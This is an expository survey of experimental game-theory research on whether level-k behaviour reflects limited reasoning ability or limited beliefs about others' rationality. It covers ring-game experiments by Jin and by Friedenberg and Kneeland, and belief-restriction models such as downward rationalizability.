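Response times could also help to separate ability from expectations. Alaoui and Penta assume that a player first works out as many steps of the game as she can and then decides how many of them to use. A subject who understands five steps but plays at level 3 should then take about as long as one who plays at level 5, and longer than one who understands only three. But a player who stops thinking one step past the level she expects of her opponent would make the same choices in less time. Both accounts are consistent with longer times for higher levels.

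### Letting one player move last

*Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* (Jin, 2018) separates ability from expectations without labels, tutorials or changes in stakes, by letting one player in a ring game move after seeing what the others chose. Subjects played one pair of ring games in which everyone moved at once, one pair in which Player 2 moved last and one pair in which Player 3 moved last. The table shows payoffs from the pair in which Player 2 moved last, in the same format as the earlier ring games. It omits Player 4, whose payoffs depend on Player 3's choice.

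| Action | Player 1, Game 1 | Player 1, Game 2 | Player 2 (moves last) | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 8, 24, 16 | 18, 6, 32 | 8, 18, 36 | 20, 10, 26 |
| **b** | 24, 28, 40 | 8, 24, 16 | 28, 32, 6 | 34, 8, 14 |
| **c** | 18, 6, 32 | 24, 28, 40 | 16, 40, 8 | 16, 32, 10 |

In Game 1, Player 1's dominant action is b. Player 2 sees b and responds with c, which pays him 40, so Player 3 should choose a, which pays 26 against c. In Game 2, the same reasoning leads Player 1 to choose c, Player 2 to choose a, and Player 3 to choose b.

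If everyone moved at once, Player 3 would need to believe that Player 2 believes that Player 1 is rational. Here Player 2 sees Player 1's move, so Player 3 only has to believe that both of them are rational. She still has to work through all three tables, so her calculation is just as long, but she has to assume less about Player 2.

A subject at order 2 in the simultaneous games trusts Player 1 to be rational but did not find the IU strategy as Player 3. If low expectations of Player 2 held her back, she should find it when Player 2 moves last. If she still fails, the calculation seems to be too long for her. For subjects at order 3, the same test uses their choices as Player 4.

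Jin recruited 184 undergraduates at Berkeley, who each made 24 choices and had at most 60 seconds for each. The analysis covers 179 of the students. More than 90 percent responded correctly when they moved last, so they had little trouble finding simple best responses.

| Order in the simultaneous games | Subjects | Could not take another step | Could, but expected too little of others | Fitted neither |
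|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 21 | 21 | 8 |
| 3 | 39 | 20 | 15 | 4 |

Jin says that about half of these subjects had reached the limit of their ability. They were 41 of 89, or 46 percent, and 53 percent without the 12 who fitted neither explanation. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which subjects took at the end, support the division at order 2. Those who could not take another step scored much lower than those who could, although the two groups had behaved alike in the simultaneous games. At order 3, the scores did not differ significantly.

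Partial trust is less of a problem here than in Kneeland's classification. A subject who plays the IU strategy as Player 2 in both of Jin's simultaneous games must think that Player 1 is rational with a probability of at least one third, if she expects a random choice otherwise. If she gives Player 2 the same chance of responding correctly when he moves last, the probability that both are rational is one ninth. With the payoffs in the table, Player 3's IU strategies are optimal whenever that probability is above about 4 percent. A subject who failed as Player 3 is therefore unlikely to have worked out the solution and failed only because she didn't trust the others.

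Those payoffs make it less clear why other subjects succeeded. In Jin's simultaneous games, the IU strategy is Player 3's best choice in both games only if she gives Player 2's IU strategy a weight of at least one third on top of random choice. Some subjects may have succeeded in the sequential games because those games required less trust, rather than because Player 2 could see Player 1's move. Either way, they could do the calculation, so Jin's classification of them as able to go further holds.

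The classification also assumes that a subject has the same ability in both kinds of game. If sequential games are easier to think about, some subjects who had reached their limit in the simultaneous games would pass the sequential test, and Jin's count of those at their limit would be too low. The count may also be too low because ability here means following a chain of best responses across several tables. A subject might do that and still be unable to think about what Player 2 thinks Player 1 will do, which the sequential game doesn't require. Friedenberg and Kneeland use a broader notion of ability than either of these, which also covers players who follow some method other than maximizing expected utility.

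Mistakes, on the other hand, make the count of subjects at their limit too high. At order 2, the division depends only on a subject's choices as Player 3 in the two games in the table. If subjects err on 10 percent of their choices, 19 percent of those who could take another step would get at least one of the two wrong and count as unable to go further, assuming that Jin assigns ties to the lower category, as Kneeland did. A subject who is at her limit would pass by accident at most about 5 percent of the time. Correcting for both kinds of misclassification would change the split at order 2 from 21 at their limit and 21 not to roughly 17 and 25.

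The test can't classify subjects at order 1, because they don't expect even Player 1 to be rational, and letting someone else move last gives them no reason to change their minds. Classifying the 30 subjects at order 4 in the same way would require a fifth player in the ring.

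## Believing that others follow a method without believing they are rational

Jin's sequential games test whether a subject can follow a chain of best responses through several payoff tables. People may also struggle with beliefs about beliefs. Psychologists have found that people lose track of sentences like "I think that you think that I think" beyond a certain length, even when the sentences aren't about rationality. Friedenberg and Kneeland asked whether this limit explains why subjects depart from RCBR. They looked for subjects whose reasoning about others goes more layers deep than their reasoning about others' rationality.

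### Strategic players and rational players

A player is strategic if she follows some method that depends on the game. Maximizing expected utility given a belief is one such method, so every rational player is strategic, but a strategic player need not be rational. For example, a player whose lucky number is 6 might choose an action because it could pay 6, even when another action is dominant. She is irrational, but she is strategic because her choice depends on the payoffs. Someone who tosses a coin or always takes the top row is neither rational nor strategic.

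A player's strategic bound counts layers in the same way as her rationality bound, with "strategic" in place of "rational". Ann's strategic bound can't be below her rationality bound, because anyone who believes that Bob is rational also believes that he is strategic. It also can't exceed the number of layers she can think through. So if her strategic bound is 3 and her rationality bound is 1, she can think through three layers, and her rationality bound is 1 for some reason other than limited ability. For example, she may be a lawyer who has faced Bob in many cases and isn't prepared to bet everything on his being rational.

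The difference matters outside the laboratory. Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016), in *Bounded Reasoning*, an earlier draft of the project, point out that people may think harder about important decisions, so a limit on their ability to reason may disappear when the stakes are high. But doubts based on experience of the other person may well persist. For example, two executives can devote every resource to a negotiation and still not believe that the other is rational.

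Friedenberg and Kneeland argue that the methods in the previous section can't settle this question. A subject may expect different choices from mathematicians than from humanities students while reasoning about both to the same depth. A tutorial may raise her ability, but her choices afterwards don't show whether her rationality bound rose with it. The second objection depends on what "ability" means. Alaoui and Penta used it to mean understanding how the best responses in a particular game lead to its solution, and a tutorial does test that.

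### Relabelling one player's rows

Friedenberg and Kneeland's test relies on two games that differ only in the labels on Player 1's rows. In the two-player version, I call her rows dominant, steady, lucky-6 and poor.

| Player 1's row | Her payoffs when Player 2 chooses a, b, c, d | Label in Game 1 | Label in Game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 17, 15, 18, 16 | a | d |
| Steady | 15, 14, 15, 15 | b | b |
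| Lucky-6 | 6, 4, 14, 8 | c | a |
| Poor | 12, 2, 2, 10 | d | c |

Player 2's payoffs are the same in both games.

| If Player 1 chooses | a pays Player 2 | b pays him | c pays him | d pays him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 8 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| **b** | 14 | 4 | 17 | 6 |
| **c** | 4 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| **d** | 18 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose Player 2 is rational and believes that Player 1 is too. He expects Player 1 to play a in Game 1 and d in Game 2, so he plays b in Game 1 and a in Game 2. This is his IU strategy, written (b, a).

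Suppose he thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Player 1 is rational and a 20 percent chance that she follows her lucky number. In Game 1 he expects a with probability 0.8 and c with probability 0.2, so d pays him 15.2 on average and b only 13.2. In Game 2 he expects d with probability 0.8 and a with probability 0.2, so his best response is a, which pays 16 on average. He therefore chooses (d, a). His action changes between the games, but not in the way that belief in rationality requires.

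Finally, suppose he believes that Player 1 is not strategic. Only her payoffs differ between the games, and he thinks she ignores them, so he expects her to behave the same way in both. His own payoffs are also the same, so he repeats his action.

These inferences rest on two principles. Under the principle of non-strategic reasoning, a player who believes that the others are not strategic expects the same behavior from them in both games and in every position. Under the principle of strategic reasoning, a player who believes that the other player is strategic and has the same expectations in both games expects that player's method to carry over to the new labels. If Player 2 gives the lucky-6 row a 20 percent chance in Game 1, he must give it the same chance in Game 2. He can't expect Player 1 to maximize her payoff in one game and follow her lucky number in the other.

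Player 2 has 16 possible patterns of choice. Friedenberg and Kneeland assume that he is rational. They give each pattern the highest rationality bound and the lowest strategic bound consistent with it, to avoid exaggerating the difference between the two bounds.

| Player 2's choices in Games 1 and 2 | Number of patterns | Rationality bound | Strategic bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (b, a), the IU strategy | 1 | 2 | 2 | No |
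| Same action twice | 4 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Other switches that fit a strategic Player 1, such as (d, a) | 7 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Remaining switches, such as (a, b) | 4 | 1 | None | Not classified |

The pattern (c, c) shows how cautious this is. It is a best response to a Player 1 who always plays b, whatever her payoffs, so a Player 2 who chooses it gets a strategic bound of 1. He gets that bound even if he chose (c, c) because he expected a strategic Player 1 to take the steady row, which is labeled b in both games.

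The pattern (a, b) is inconsistent with Player 2 believing that Player 1 is strategic. Player 2 would choose b in Game 2 only if he thought the lucky-6 row was the most likely. He would then expect Player 1 to choose c in Game 1, so he would choose d, which pays him 20, over a, which pays him 4.

Kneeland's exclusion restriction assumes away a Player 2 who expects to face a lucky-number player, because this Player 2 responds to the payoffs of someone he may think is irrational. Friedenberg and Kneeland count this behavior as evidence of such beliefs.

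### Four positions

The experiment used the same idea in a four-player ring, which allows bounds up to 4. Friedenberg and Kneeland call it a permuted ring game because the two games differ only by a permutation of Player 1's rows, so Players 2, 3 and 4 have the same payoffs in both.

A subject with a strategic bound of 2 believes that the others are strategic but don't believe anyone else is. As Player 3, she therefore expects Player 2 to ignore Player 1's payoffs and repeat his action, so she repeats hers. If she changes her action as Player 3, she must expect Player 2 to change his. In general, a subject's strategic bound is the last position in which she changes her action between the games, provided that her choices as Player 2 are consistent with believing that Player 1 is strategic.

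A subject who never switches after Player 1's position gets a strategic bound of 1 only if a single belief about the others can justify all her choices. Suppose she always chooses a as Players 2, 3 and 4. When she is Player 2, a is a best response only if she thinks c is less than half as likely as b and d together. When she is Player 4, a is a best response only if she thinks c is more likely than b and d together. She must therefore expect different behavior in different positions, so her strategic bound is 2 and she has a gap even though she never switched.

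### What the subjects did

The subjects were 295 undergraduates at University College London, who took part online with their cameras on. They earned £15 on average from the games, plus £3.50 for finishing. Friedenberg and Kneeland randomly assigned 147 to the identification treatment, which used the rows shown above, and 148 to the comparative static treatment, which used a different arrangement of Player 1's rows.

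Setting aside the 27 subjects who chose a dominated action and one whose choices fitted no strategic bound leaves 267.

| Strategic bound | Rationality bound 1 | Rationality bound 2 | Rationality bound 3 | Rationality bound 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | – | – | – | 39 |
| 2 | 36 | 21 | – | – | 57 |
| 3 | 17 | 17 | 4 | – | 38 |
| 4 | 40 | 46 | 3 | 44 | 133 |
| All | 132 | 84 | 7 | 44 | 267 |

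The subjects on the diagonal had equal rationality and strategic bounds, and the other 159, or 60 percent, had a gap between the two. The share with a gap was 67 percent in the identification treatment and 51 percent in the comparative static treatment. About half of the subjects had the lowest rationality bound and half had the highest strategic bound.

Friedenberg and Kneeland also calculated what each subject would earn on average against the choices that all the subjects actually made.

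| Strategic bound | Average earnings without a gap | Average earnings with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £14.89 | – |
| 2 | £15.70 | £15.63 |
| 3 | £14.06 | £15.44 |
| 4 | £13.31 | £14.61 |

Among subjects with a strategic bound of 3 or 4, those with a gap earned significantly more than those without. These bounds include 123 of the 159 subjects with a gap. At a bound of 2 there was no significant difference. The 44 subjects who played the IU strategy everywhere chose as if everyone else satisfied RCBR, which most people didn't, and they earned the least of any group.

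Friedenberg and Kneeland suggest that some subjects may have been able to reason further about rationality and chose not to. The earnings are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it. Subjects with a strategic bound of 1, who repeated their actions, also earned more than subjects who had a strategic bound of 4 and a gap. Doing well in this experiment required a reasonable guess about the others, which takes little depth of reasoning.

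### Mistakes that look like strategy

The two bounds are conservative about subjects' beliefs but don't allow for mistakes. A mistake usually turns a repeated action into a switch, which raises the strategic bound. Under Friedenberg and Kneeland's classification, a subject who chooses the dominant row as Player 1 and clicks at random in the other three positions would show a gap about 68 percent of the time. So the 60 percent figure means little unless most subjects chose deliberately.

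The Player 1 choices suggest an error rate of about 5 percent. At that rate, at most 26 percent of subjects would make an error in their other six choices. For errors alone to produce gaps in 60 percent of subjects, the rate would have to be about 14 percent, which is conceivable because the later positions are harder.

The comparative static treatment provides a better test. Player 1's dominant row is still labeled a and d in the two games, but the steady row is now labeled d and c, the lucky-6 row c and b, and the poor row b and a. If mistakes are the only explanation, Player 2's choices should have the same distribution in both treatments, because his own payoffs haven't changed. If he is responding to what an irrational Player 1 might do, the distributions can differ.

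The comparison for each position included only subjects whose strategic bound was at least that high.

| Position | A non-IU pattern more common in the identification treatment | Share, identification | Share, comparative static | p-value for the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 | (c, a) | 28% | 1% | .0001 |
| Player 3 | (d, b) | 23% | 9% | .66 |
| Player 4 | (d, c) | 23% | 10% | .84 |

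The p-values come from a deliberately conservative test that counts all 16 patterns, including many that subjects never chose. Counting only the patterns that occurred lowers the p-values for Players 3 and 4 to .20 and .14, which are still not significant.

The result is most secure for Player 2, where error can't be the whole explanation. About 35 subjects chose (c, a) in the identification treatment, compared with about one in the other treatment, and all of them have a gap. The difference is roughly a quarter of the 140 classified subjects in the identification treatment.

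The evidence for Players 3 and 4 is weaker. At least 66 of the 159 gaps belong to subjects who played the IU strategy as Player 2 and have a gap only because of how they switched in later positions. If all the non-IU switching in those positions were error, at most 93 subjects, or 35 percent, would still have a gap. But the tests compared only 93 subjects with 78 for Player 3, and 70 with 63 for Player 4. These are small samples for 16 possible patterns, so the failure to find a difference isn't evidence that there is none.

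The patterns in the table also form a chain that random errors would be unlikely to produce. The best response to (c, a) is (d, b), and the best response to (d, b) is (d, c). A subject who would choose (c, a) as Player 2, and expects others to do the same, would therefore make the choices that are unusually common in the identification treatment.

### What doubtful players expect

The strategic category is broad, and the 68 percent figure suggests that most patterns of choice fit it. Friedenberg and Kneeland therefore proposed a narrower account, the heuristic beliefs model, in which a player thinks that the person before her in the ring is either rational or follows a rule of thumb that depends only on his own payoffs. The three most important rules are to choose the row with the highest maximum payoff, the highest minimum, or the highest total. She need not know which rule he uses, but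 if one row ranks higher than another on all three, she must consider it at least as likely to be chosen.

Friedenberg and Kneeland designed Player 1's payoffs so that all three rules rank the rows in the same order, with the dominant row first, then the steady row, the lucky-6 row and the poor row. The experiment therefore can't show which rule subjects had in mind. A subject who expects Player 1 to be rational but careless, and to avoid the mistakes that lower the payoff most, would also rank the rows in this order.

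The model explains why (c, a) was popular in only one treatment. Suppose Player 2 assigns probability *p* to the dominant row and 1 − *p* to the steady row. In Game 1 of the identification treatment, his expected payoff is 16*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from b and 15*p* + 17(1 − *p*) from c, so b is better only if *p* is above 13/14, or about 93 percent. In Game 2, a is his best response whenever *p* is above 3/17. He therefore chooses (c, a) for any *p* between 3/17 and 13/14.

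In the comparative static treatment, the steady row in Game 1 is d, and b is Player 2's best response when *p* is above 1/2. The steady row in Game 2 is c, so a gives him 18*p* + 4(1 − *p*) and d gives him 10*p* + 20(1 − *p*). The IU strategy is therefore best whenever *p* is above 2/3. A Player 2 who is 85 percent sure that Player 1 is rational would look 2-rational in this treatment but only 1-rational in the other.

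Both thresholds are lower if Player 2 spreads his doubt over several rows. In the identification treatment, the steady row makes c more attractive and the lucky-6 row makes d more attractive, so the two effects partly offset. Across all the beliefs the model allows, the lowest confidence at which the IU strategy can be best is 121/158 (77 percent) in the identification treatment and 80/137 (58 percent) in the comparative static treatment.

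These numbers also show that a gap may indicate little distrust. A Player 2 who chooses (c, a) may think there is only an 8 percent chance that Player 1 will take the steady row. Subjects in fact took one of the dominated rows in between 5 and 9 percent of their choices as Player 1, so many people with a rationality bound of 1 may trust others nearly as much as the evidence warrants.

The model fits 88 percent of the rational subjects. All 108 subjects without a gap fit it automatically, so only the other 159 test it. About 127 of them, or 80 percent, fit the model, although it allows only about 7 percent of the patterns with a gap in the identification treatment and 10 percent in the comparative static treatment. This is better evidence that most gaps come from deliberate choices than the treatment comparison is, because it covers all four positions.

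The treatments also differed in the way the model predicts.

| Treatment | Rationality bound 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 53% | 31% | 4% | 11% |
| Comparative static | 46% | 31% | 1% | 22% |

The difference is significant (p = .04), but the distributions of strategic bounds don't differ significantly (p = .22). Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group had more trusting people. Friedenberg and Kneeland suggest that people's true orders of rationality may be more stable across games than their measured ones, because the payoffs affect how much doubt a choice reveals.

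### Other ring games

The model can also explain why results differ between laboratories. In Kneeland's 2015 games, a Player 2 who puts his remaining probability on Player 1's second-best row needs to put only 2/7 on the dominant row to choose the IU strategy. The model requires the dominant row to be at least as likely as the second-best, so he always meets this threshold. The threshold is highest in the modified games that Zhao tested with Charles Sprenger, which gave Players 2, 3 and 4 an attractive focal action.

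| Games, from least to most confidence needed | Rational subjects who played the IU strategy as Player 2 |
|---|---|
| Kneeland's | 76% |
| Comparative static treatment | 57% |
| Identification treatment | 48% |
| Zhao's modified games | under 18% |

The shares fall as the required confidence rises. This comparison was made after the fact, and the four sets of games also differed in number of actions and subject pool, so it is suggestive at best.

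In Zhao and Sprenger's focal classification, a subject is certain either that the other player is rational or that he will take the focal action. Someone with either belief plays the IU strategy in both games or repeats an action. But 40 percent of their subjects, as Player 2, played the IU strategy in one modified game and the focal action in the other, which the classification does not allow. The heuristic beliefs model allows this switch because it lets Player 2 be partly confident.

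Another part of Zhao and Sprenger's experiment gives direct evidence about subjects' ability. After the ring games, each subject played four more, one in each position, with payoffs almost identical to those of the modified games. The other three players were computers. Subjects read in the instructions that the computers would choose whatever earned them the most and that the computer in Player 1's position had chosen its dominant action. In these games, 45.5 percent of subjects made the IU choice in every position. None of the 200 subjects had reached order 4 in the modified games, which they played against people.

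The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of beliefs, because subjects had only one choice to get right in each position, had just practiced on 16 ring games, and were given the starting point of the chain in the instructions. But many subjects who didn't follow the chain against people were apparently able to. Another 21.5 percent took the focal action throughout, even though they had no reason to doubt how the computers would behave, and some of them probably couldn't do the calculation. Jin's finding that about half of the subjects at orders 2 and 3 were at their limit is therefore compatible with a 60 percent gap. A subject may be able to think about what Player 2 thinks of Player 1 without being able to work out the best response three tables later.

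### From orders to degrees of confidence

In the 2016 draft, Friedenberg and colleagues used the word "cognitive" for what the 2023 paper calls "strategic". They reanalyzed Kneeland's 2015 data and put 12 percent of subjects at a cognitive bound of 1, 22 percent at 2, 28 percent at 3 and 38 percent at 4 or more. In the top group, 54 percent had a rationality bound below their cognitive bound, as did about 31 percent of all subjects. Under the 2023 paper's definitions, the share of all subjects with such a gap is 38 percent for the same data. The heuristic beliefs model fits 81 percent of Kneeland's rational subjects.

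To rule out error, the 2016 draft simulated subjects who choose with random noise and found that they didn't reproduce the pattern in the data. That conclusion depends on the assumed form of the noise. The second treatment in the later experiment made it depend much less on that assumption, since errors that ignore Player 1's payoffs should be the same in both treatments. *From Anchors to Hierarchies*, by Friedenberg, Brandenburger and Kneeland, addresses the related problem of identifying orders of reasoning.

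The 2016 draft also includes a small game that shows why partial confidence matters for prediction. Bob chooses L, which always pays him 0, or R, which always pays him 5. Ann's payoffs are below, where *x* can be any number less than 10.

| Ann's action | Bob chooses L | Bob chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 10 | 0 |
| **D** | *x* | 10 |

If Ann is certain that Bob is rational, she expects R and chooses D. If she is certain that he is irrational, she expects L and chooses U. Neither choice depends on *x*, so if everyone were certain one way or the other, an experimenter could measure Ann's order of rationality at one value of *x* and predict her choice at any other.

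If she instead thinks Bob is rational with probability *p*, D is better for her when *p* is above (10 − *x*)/(20 − *x*). This threshold is 50 percent at *x* = 0 and 90 percent at *x* = −80. If Ann is 80 percent confident that Bob is rational, she chooses D at *x* = 0 and U at *x* = −80, and her measured rationality bound falls from 2 to 1 although her opinion of Bob hasn't changed.

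## Level-k models as restrictions on beliefs

To predict whether Ann chooses D when *x* is −80, a theorist has to assume something about how confident she is in Bob, and any such assumption is a belief restriction. Level-k models also restrict beliefs, because they fix what a level-1 player expects and, through her, what every higher-level player expects. The same choices lead to different conclusions when these models are treated as limits on what people believe rather than, as economists often present them, as accounts of how many steps of reasoning people do.

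### Deletion with permitted beliefs only

Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi developed Δ-rationalizability, a deletion procedure for games with belief restrictions, where Δ stands for the set of beliefs each player may hold. In every round, an action survives if it is a best response to some permitted belief that gives probability 1 to the opponents' actions that survived the previous round. Liu and Ziegler (2025) explain in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* that the actions left at the end are those that players can choose if they are rational, their beliefs obey the restrictions, and all of this is common belief.

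In the T/B game, suppose Player 2 must give T a probability of at least three quarters, perhaps because everybody knows that people favour the top row. C is a best response only when T has a probability of at most two thirds, so C disappears in round 1 together with R. Without the restriction, C survives two rounds and a 2-rational Player 2 can choose it. An experimenter who assumed the restriction would therefore treat a choice of C as a failure of rationality, when the only false assumption might be the restriction.

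A restriction can also conflict with belief in rationality. If Player 1 must give R a probability of at least 0.3, only B survives round 1 for her. In round 2 she must be certain that Player 2 avoids R, which the restriction rules out, so nothing survives. This can't happen when the restrictions apply only to beliefs about the other player's private characteristics, not his actions.

The heuristic beliefs model of Friedenberg and Kneeland restricts beliefs only mildly, and much less than an anchor does, because it ranks the rows by how likely a doubtful player thinks they are without fixing their probabilities.

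### What a level restricts

In a level-k model, a level-1 player's belief about play must equal the anchor. A level-2 player must be certain that the other player's belief equals the anchor, a level-3 player must be certain that the other player is certain of this, and so on. Each additional level moves the restriction one order up the hierarchy of beliefs.

With a random anchor, a level-2 Player 1 in the T/B game is certain that Player 2 thinks both rows are equally likely. If she also believes he is rational, she expects him to choose C, and she chooses T.

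A level therefore combines the number of steps a player works through, her order of rationality, and what she expects others to do. Suppose a Player 2 chooses L and an experimenter with a random anchor classifies him as level 3. The classification suggests that he took three steps, is 3-rational, and expects T because he thinks Player 1 expects C. He may instead have a hunch that people take the top row. In that case he took one step and need not believe anything about Player 1's rationality. If the experimenter had assumed that level-0 players take the top row, the same choice would count as level 1.

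Oskar Morgenstern observed in 1935 that the chain of reactions people imagine "breaks off comparatively soon". Economists still disagree about whether a player's level is the point where her own reasoning stops or the point where she expects other people's reasoning to stop. Liu and Ziegler find the first view in Stahl and Wilson's early work and the second in the work of Vincent Crawford, who thinks that people stop at low levels mainly because they don't expect others to go higher.

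### An anchor that excludes nothing

In *Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games*, Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2020) add an anchor to the type structures of epistemic game theory. A 1-type's belief about play is the anchor, a 2-type is certain that the other player is a 1-type, a 3-type is certain that the other player is a 2-type, and so on. A structure is complete if the anchor is the only restriction, so that every belief about *k*-types is held by some (*k* + 1)-type.

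Brandenburger and colleagues proved that *m*-rational players in a complete structure make exactly the choices of players at level *m* or higher only if one matches types to orders of rationality. The *k*-types who are *k*-rational choose exactly the level-*k* actions. But across all types, *m*-rational players can choose every *m*-rationalizable action, as they could without an anchor.

An undercutting game shows why. Two players each name a number from 1 to 10. A player wins 1 by naming exactly one less than the other, or by naming 1 when the other names 1, and otherwise gets nothing. Deletion removes 10, which never wins, then 9, then 8, and so on down to 1. Suppose the anchor is certainty that the other player will name 5. Level 1 then names 4, level 2 names 3, level 3 names 2, and higher levels name 1, so nobody at level 1 or above names 7. Yet Ann can name 7, be 3-rational and hold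 beliefs that obey the anchor:

1. She is certain that Bob will name 8.
2. She thinks he will do so because he is certain that she will name 9.
3. She thinks he expects 9 because he thinks she is certain that he will name 10.
4. The Bob who names 10, at the end of this chain, expects 5 from her, as the anchor requires.

The last Bob in the chain is irrational, since his best response to 5 is 4. But 3-rationality requires Ann to believe only that Bob is rational and that he believes she is rational. She can still think that Bob thinks she doubts that he is rational. The anchor fixes what the last player in the chain expects, but the player before him responds to what the last player does.

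To recover the level-*k* predictions, a theorist has to demand more rationality from types with higher numbers. Brandenburger and colleagues point out that epistemic game theorists normally avoid this, because a researcher who can match the conditions to the beliefs may be able to justify any prediction. A type can also have more than one number. For example, if Ann expects 5 from Bob and is certain that he expects 5 from her, she is both a 1-type and a 2-type. Brandenburger and colleagues also tried two weaker versions of completeness, but with either one the *k*-rational *k*-types may not cover all the level-*k* actions.

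The result limits what an experimenter can learn from an estimated level. A level-*k* choice shows that a player's order of rationality is at most *k* only if the action survives *k* rounds of deletion but not *k* + 1. Brandenburger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small version of Nagel's game, in which three players each name a whole number from 1 to 5 and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins.

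| Number named | Level, with a random anchor | Highest order of rationality the choice allows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 or higher | any |

An experimenter who fits levels would classify a player who names 3 as someone who doesn't reason at all, although she may be 2-rational. The right-hand column stays the same if we assume that every player's beliefs derive from the random anchor. Inferring a player's order of rationality from her level would therefore give the wrong answer even if the experimenter had guessed the anchor correctly.

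### Levels as private types

Liu and Ziegler take a different route. They treat a player's level as her private type, which the other player doesn't know. Liu (2024), in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, had already derived the cognitive hierarchy model in this way. Type 0 earns the same whatever happens, so any behaviour is rational for him, including random choice. Every other type has the payoffs in the table. Two restrictions apply throughout:

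- A player who thinks she may be facing type 0 expects him to follow the anchor.
- A player of type *k* is certain that the other player's type is lower than *k*.

Deletion under these two restrictions alone gives what Liu and Ziegler call downward rationalizability. If type *k* must also be certain of facing type *k* − 1, deletion gives the level-k model. If her beliefs must instead follow a common distribution of types, truncated to the types below her own, it gives the cognitive hierarchy model.

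The table applies all three to the T/B game, with a random anchor and, for the cognitive hierarchy, the usual average of 1.5 steps. Each cell lists Player 1's possible actions, then Player 2's.

| Type | Downward rationalizability | Level-k | Cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B; C | B; C | B; C |
| 2 | T or B; C | T; C | T; C |
| 3 or higher | T or B; L or C | T; L | T; C |

A type-2 Player 1 may face a random chooser or a type-1 player who picks C. Her best response is B if she thinks the probability of facing a random chooser is above 60 percent, and T if she thinks it is lower. Downward rationalizability allows either belief. The level-k model sets this probability to zero and the cognitive hierarchy model sets it to 40 percent, so she chooses T in both.

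Player 2 types 3 and above choose L in the level-k model and C in the cognitive hierarchy model. Both models start from the same anchor, so the difference comes entirely from their beliefs about the other player's type.

Under downward rationalizability, a higher type isn't the same as a higher order of rationality. The set of possible actions grows with the type, because a player of type 5 may hold any belief that a player of type 2 may hold, whereas under ordinary rationalizability each further order of rationality can only shrink the set.

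Liu and Ziegler separate the two by tracking a player's type and the number of rounds of deletion independently. In the level-k version, a type-*k* player's possible actions are the *m*-rationalizable ones as long as *m* is below *k*. From round *k* on, they are the level-*k* actions. In the T/B game with a random anchor, this gives:

| Type | After one round | After two rounds | After three or more |
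|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B; C | B; C | B; C |
| 2 | T or B; L or C | T; C | T; C |
| 3 or higher | T or B; L or C | T; L or C | T; L |

A type-2 Player 2 who reasons for at least two rounds chooses C. A type-3 Player 2 who can manage only two rounds may also choose C. The first is limited by his beliefs about Player 1 and the second by his ability, but we can't tell them apart from that choice. The bottom row is the same for every anchor, because the T/B game takes three rounds to solve and the anchor affects a type-3 player's choice only in the third. In any dominance-solvable game, the anchor makes no difference to types at least as high as the number of rounds needed to solve it.

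Every player in this model can reason without limit. A player of type *k* has beliefs that make reasoning beyond *k* steps pointless, so she behaves as if she stopped there. Liu and Ziegler conclude that experimenters can interpret estimated levels as beliefs about opponents rather than limited ability. The model allows this interpretation but can't provide evidence for it, because it assumes unlimited reasoning. Alaoui and Penta's tutorials and Jin's sequential ring games suggest that some subjects stop because of their beliefs and others because of limited ability.

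The top row of the table also needs care. B refutes 2-rationality in the original game, yet a Player 1 of type 1 chooses it after any number of rounds because the enlarged game gives type 0 different payoffs. She expects R with probability one third because she is certain that Player 2 is rational and has nothing at stake. Liu and Ziegler have turned a doubt about rationality into a belief about payoffs, so a player's order of rationality depends on which game one uses to count it. A player will choose B whether she thinks her opponent is careless or thinks he doesn't care about the money.

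### If nobody knows the anchor

Liu and Ziegler also considered the case where the anchor could be anything. Under downward rationalizability, every type can then choose any action that isn't strictly dominated. Each such action is a best response to some belief, and that belief can be the anchor. A type-1 player can then choose the action, and so can a player of any higher type who is certain that she faces type 0. They describe this as essentially an impossibility result for experimentalists, because assuming that a player is a high type then rules out no more actions than assuming that she is rational.

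The cognitive hierarchy model does little better. If both the anchor and the distribution of types are free, it also allows all undominated actions in almost every game, because with a large enough share of type 0, all higher types best respond to the anchor. Even with a fixed anchor, all higher types can violate 2-rationality. If type 0 picks R as Player 2 and chooses randomly as Player 1, and the average is still 1.5 steps, every Player 1 above type 0 gives R a probability of at least 22 percent and so chooses B.

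The level-k model is stricter. With any anchor, a level-*k* player chooses an action that survives *k* rounds of deletion. But some actions survive even though no anchor would lead a level-*k* player to choose them, as in this game from Liu and Ziegler.

| Player 1's action | Her payoffs against l, c and r | Player 2's payoffs from l, c and r |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 6, 0, 0 | 3, 6, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 6, 0 | 3, 0, 6 |
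| **D** | 4, 4, 4 | 0, 6, 6 |

Every action is rationalizable, but l is a best response for Player 2 only if he thinks U and M are equally likely and D is impossible. A level-2 player is certain that he faces a level-1 player, who responds to one anchor. U is Player 1's best choice only if she gives l a probability of at least two thirds, and M only if she gives c at least two thirds, so no anchor makes both of them best. A level-2 Player 2 can therefore never hold the belief that l requires. RCBR allows this belief because it doesn't require Player 2 to think that Player 1 responds to a single anchor.

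In this game l becomes possible again at level 3. *From Anchors to Hierarchies*, the newer paper by Friedenberg and colleagues, contains a stronger example. Each player has four actions, and all of them are rationalizable, but some can't arise at any level above 1, whatever the anchor. The example assumes that each level responds only to the level just below. Liu and Ziegler (2026), in *Robust Downward Reasoning and Rationalizability*, let a player respond to any mixture of lower levels except level 0, and asked how small such a game can be. They proved that each player needs at least four actions and that the two players need at least nine in total, and they found a game with five actions for one player and four for the other. Two of the five actions are best responses only to beliefs that put weight on two particular opponent actions, and no anchor leads to both.

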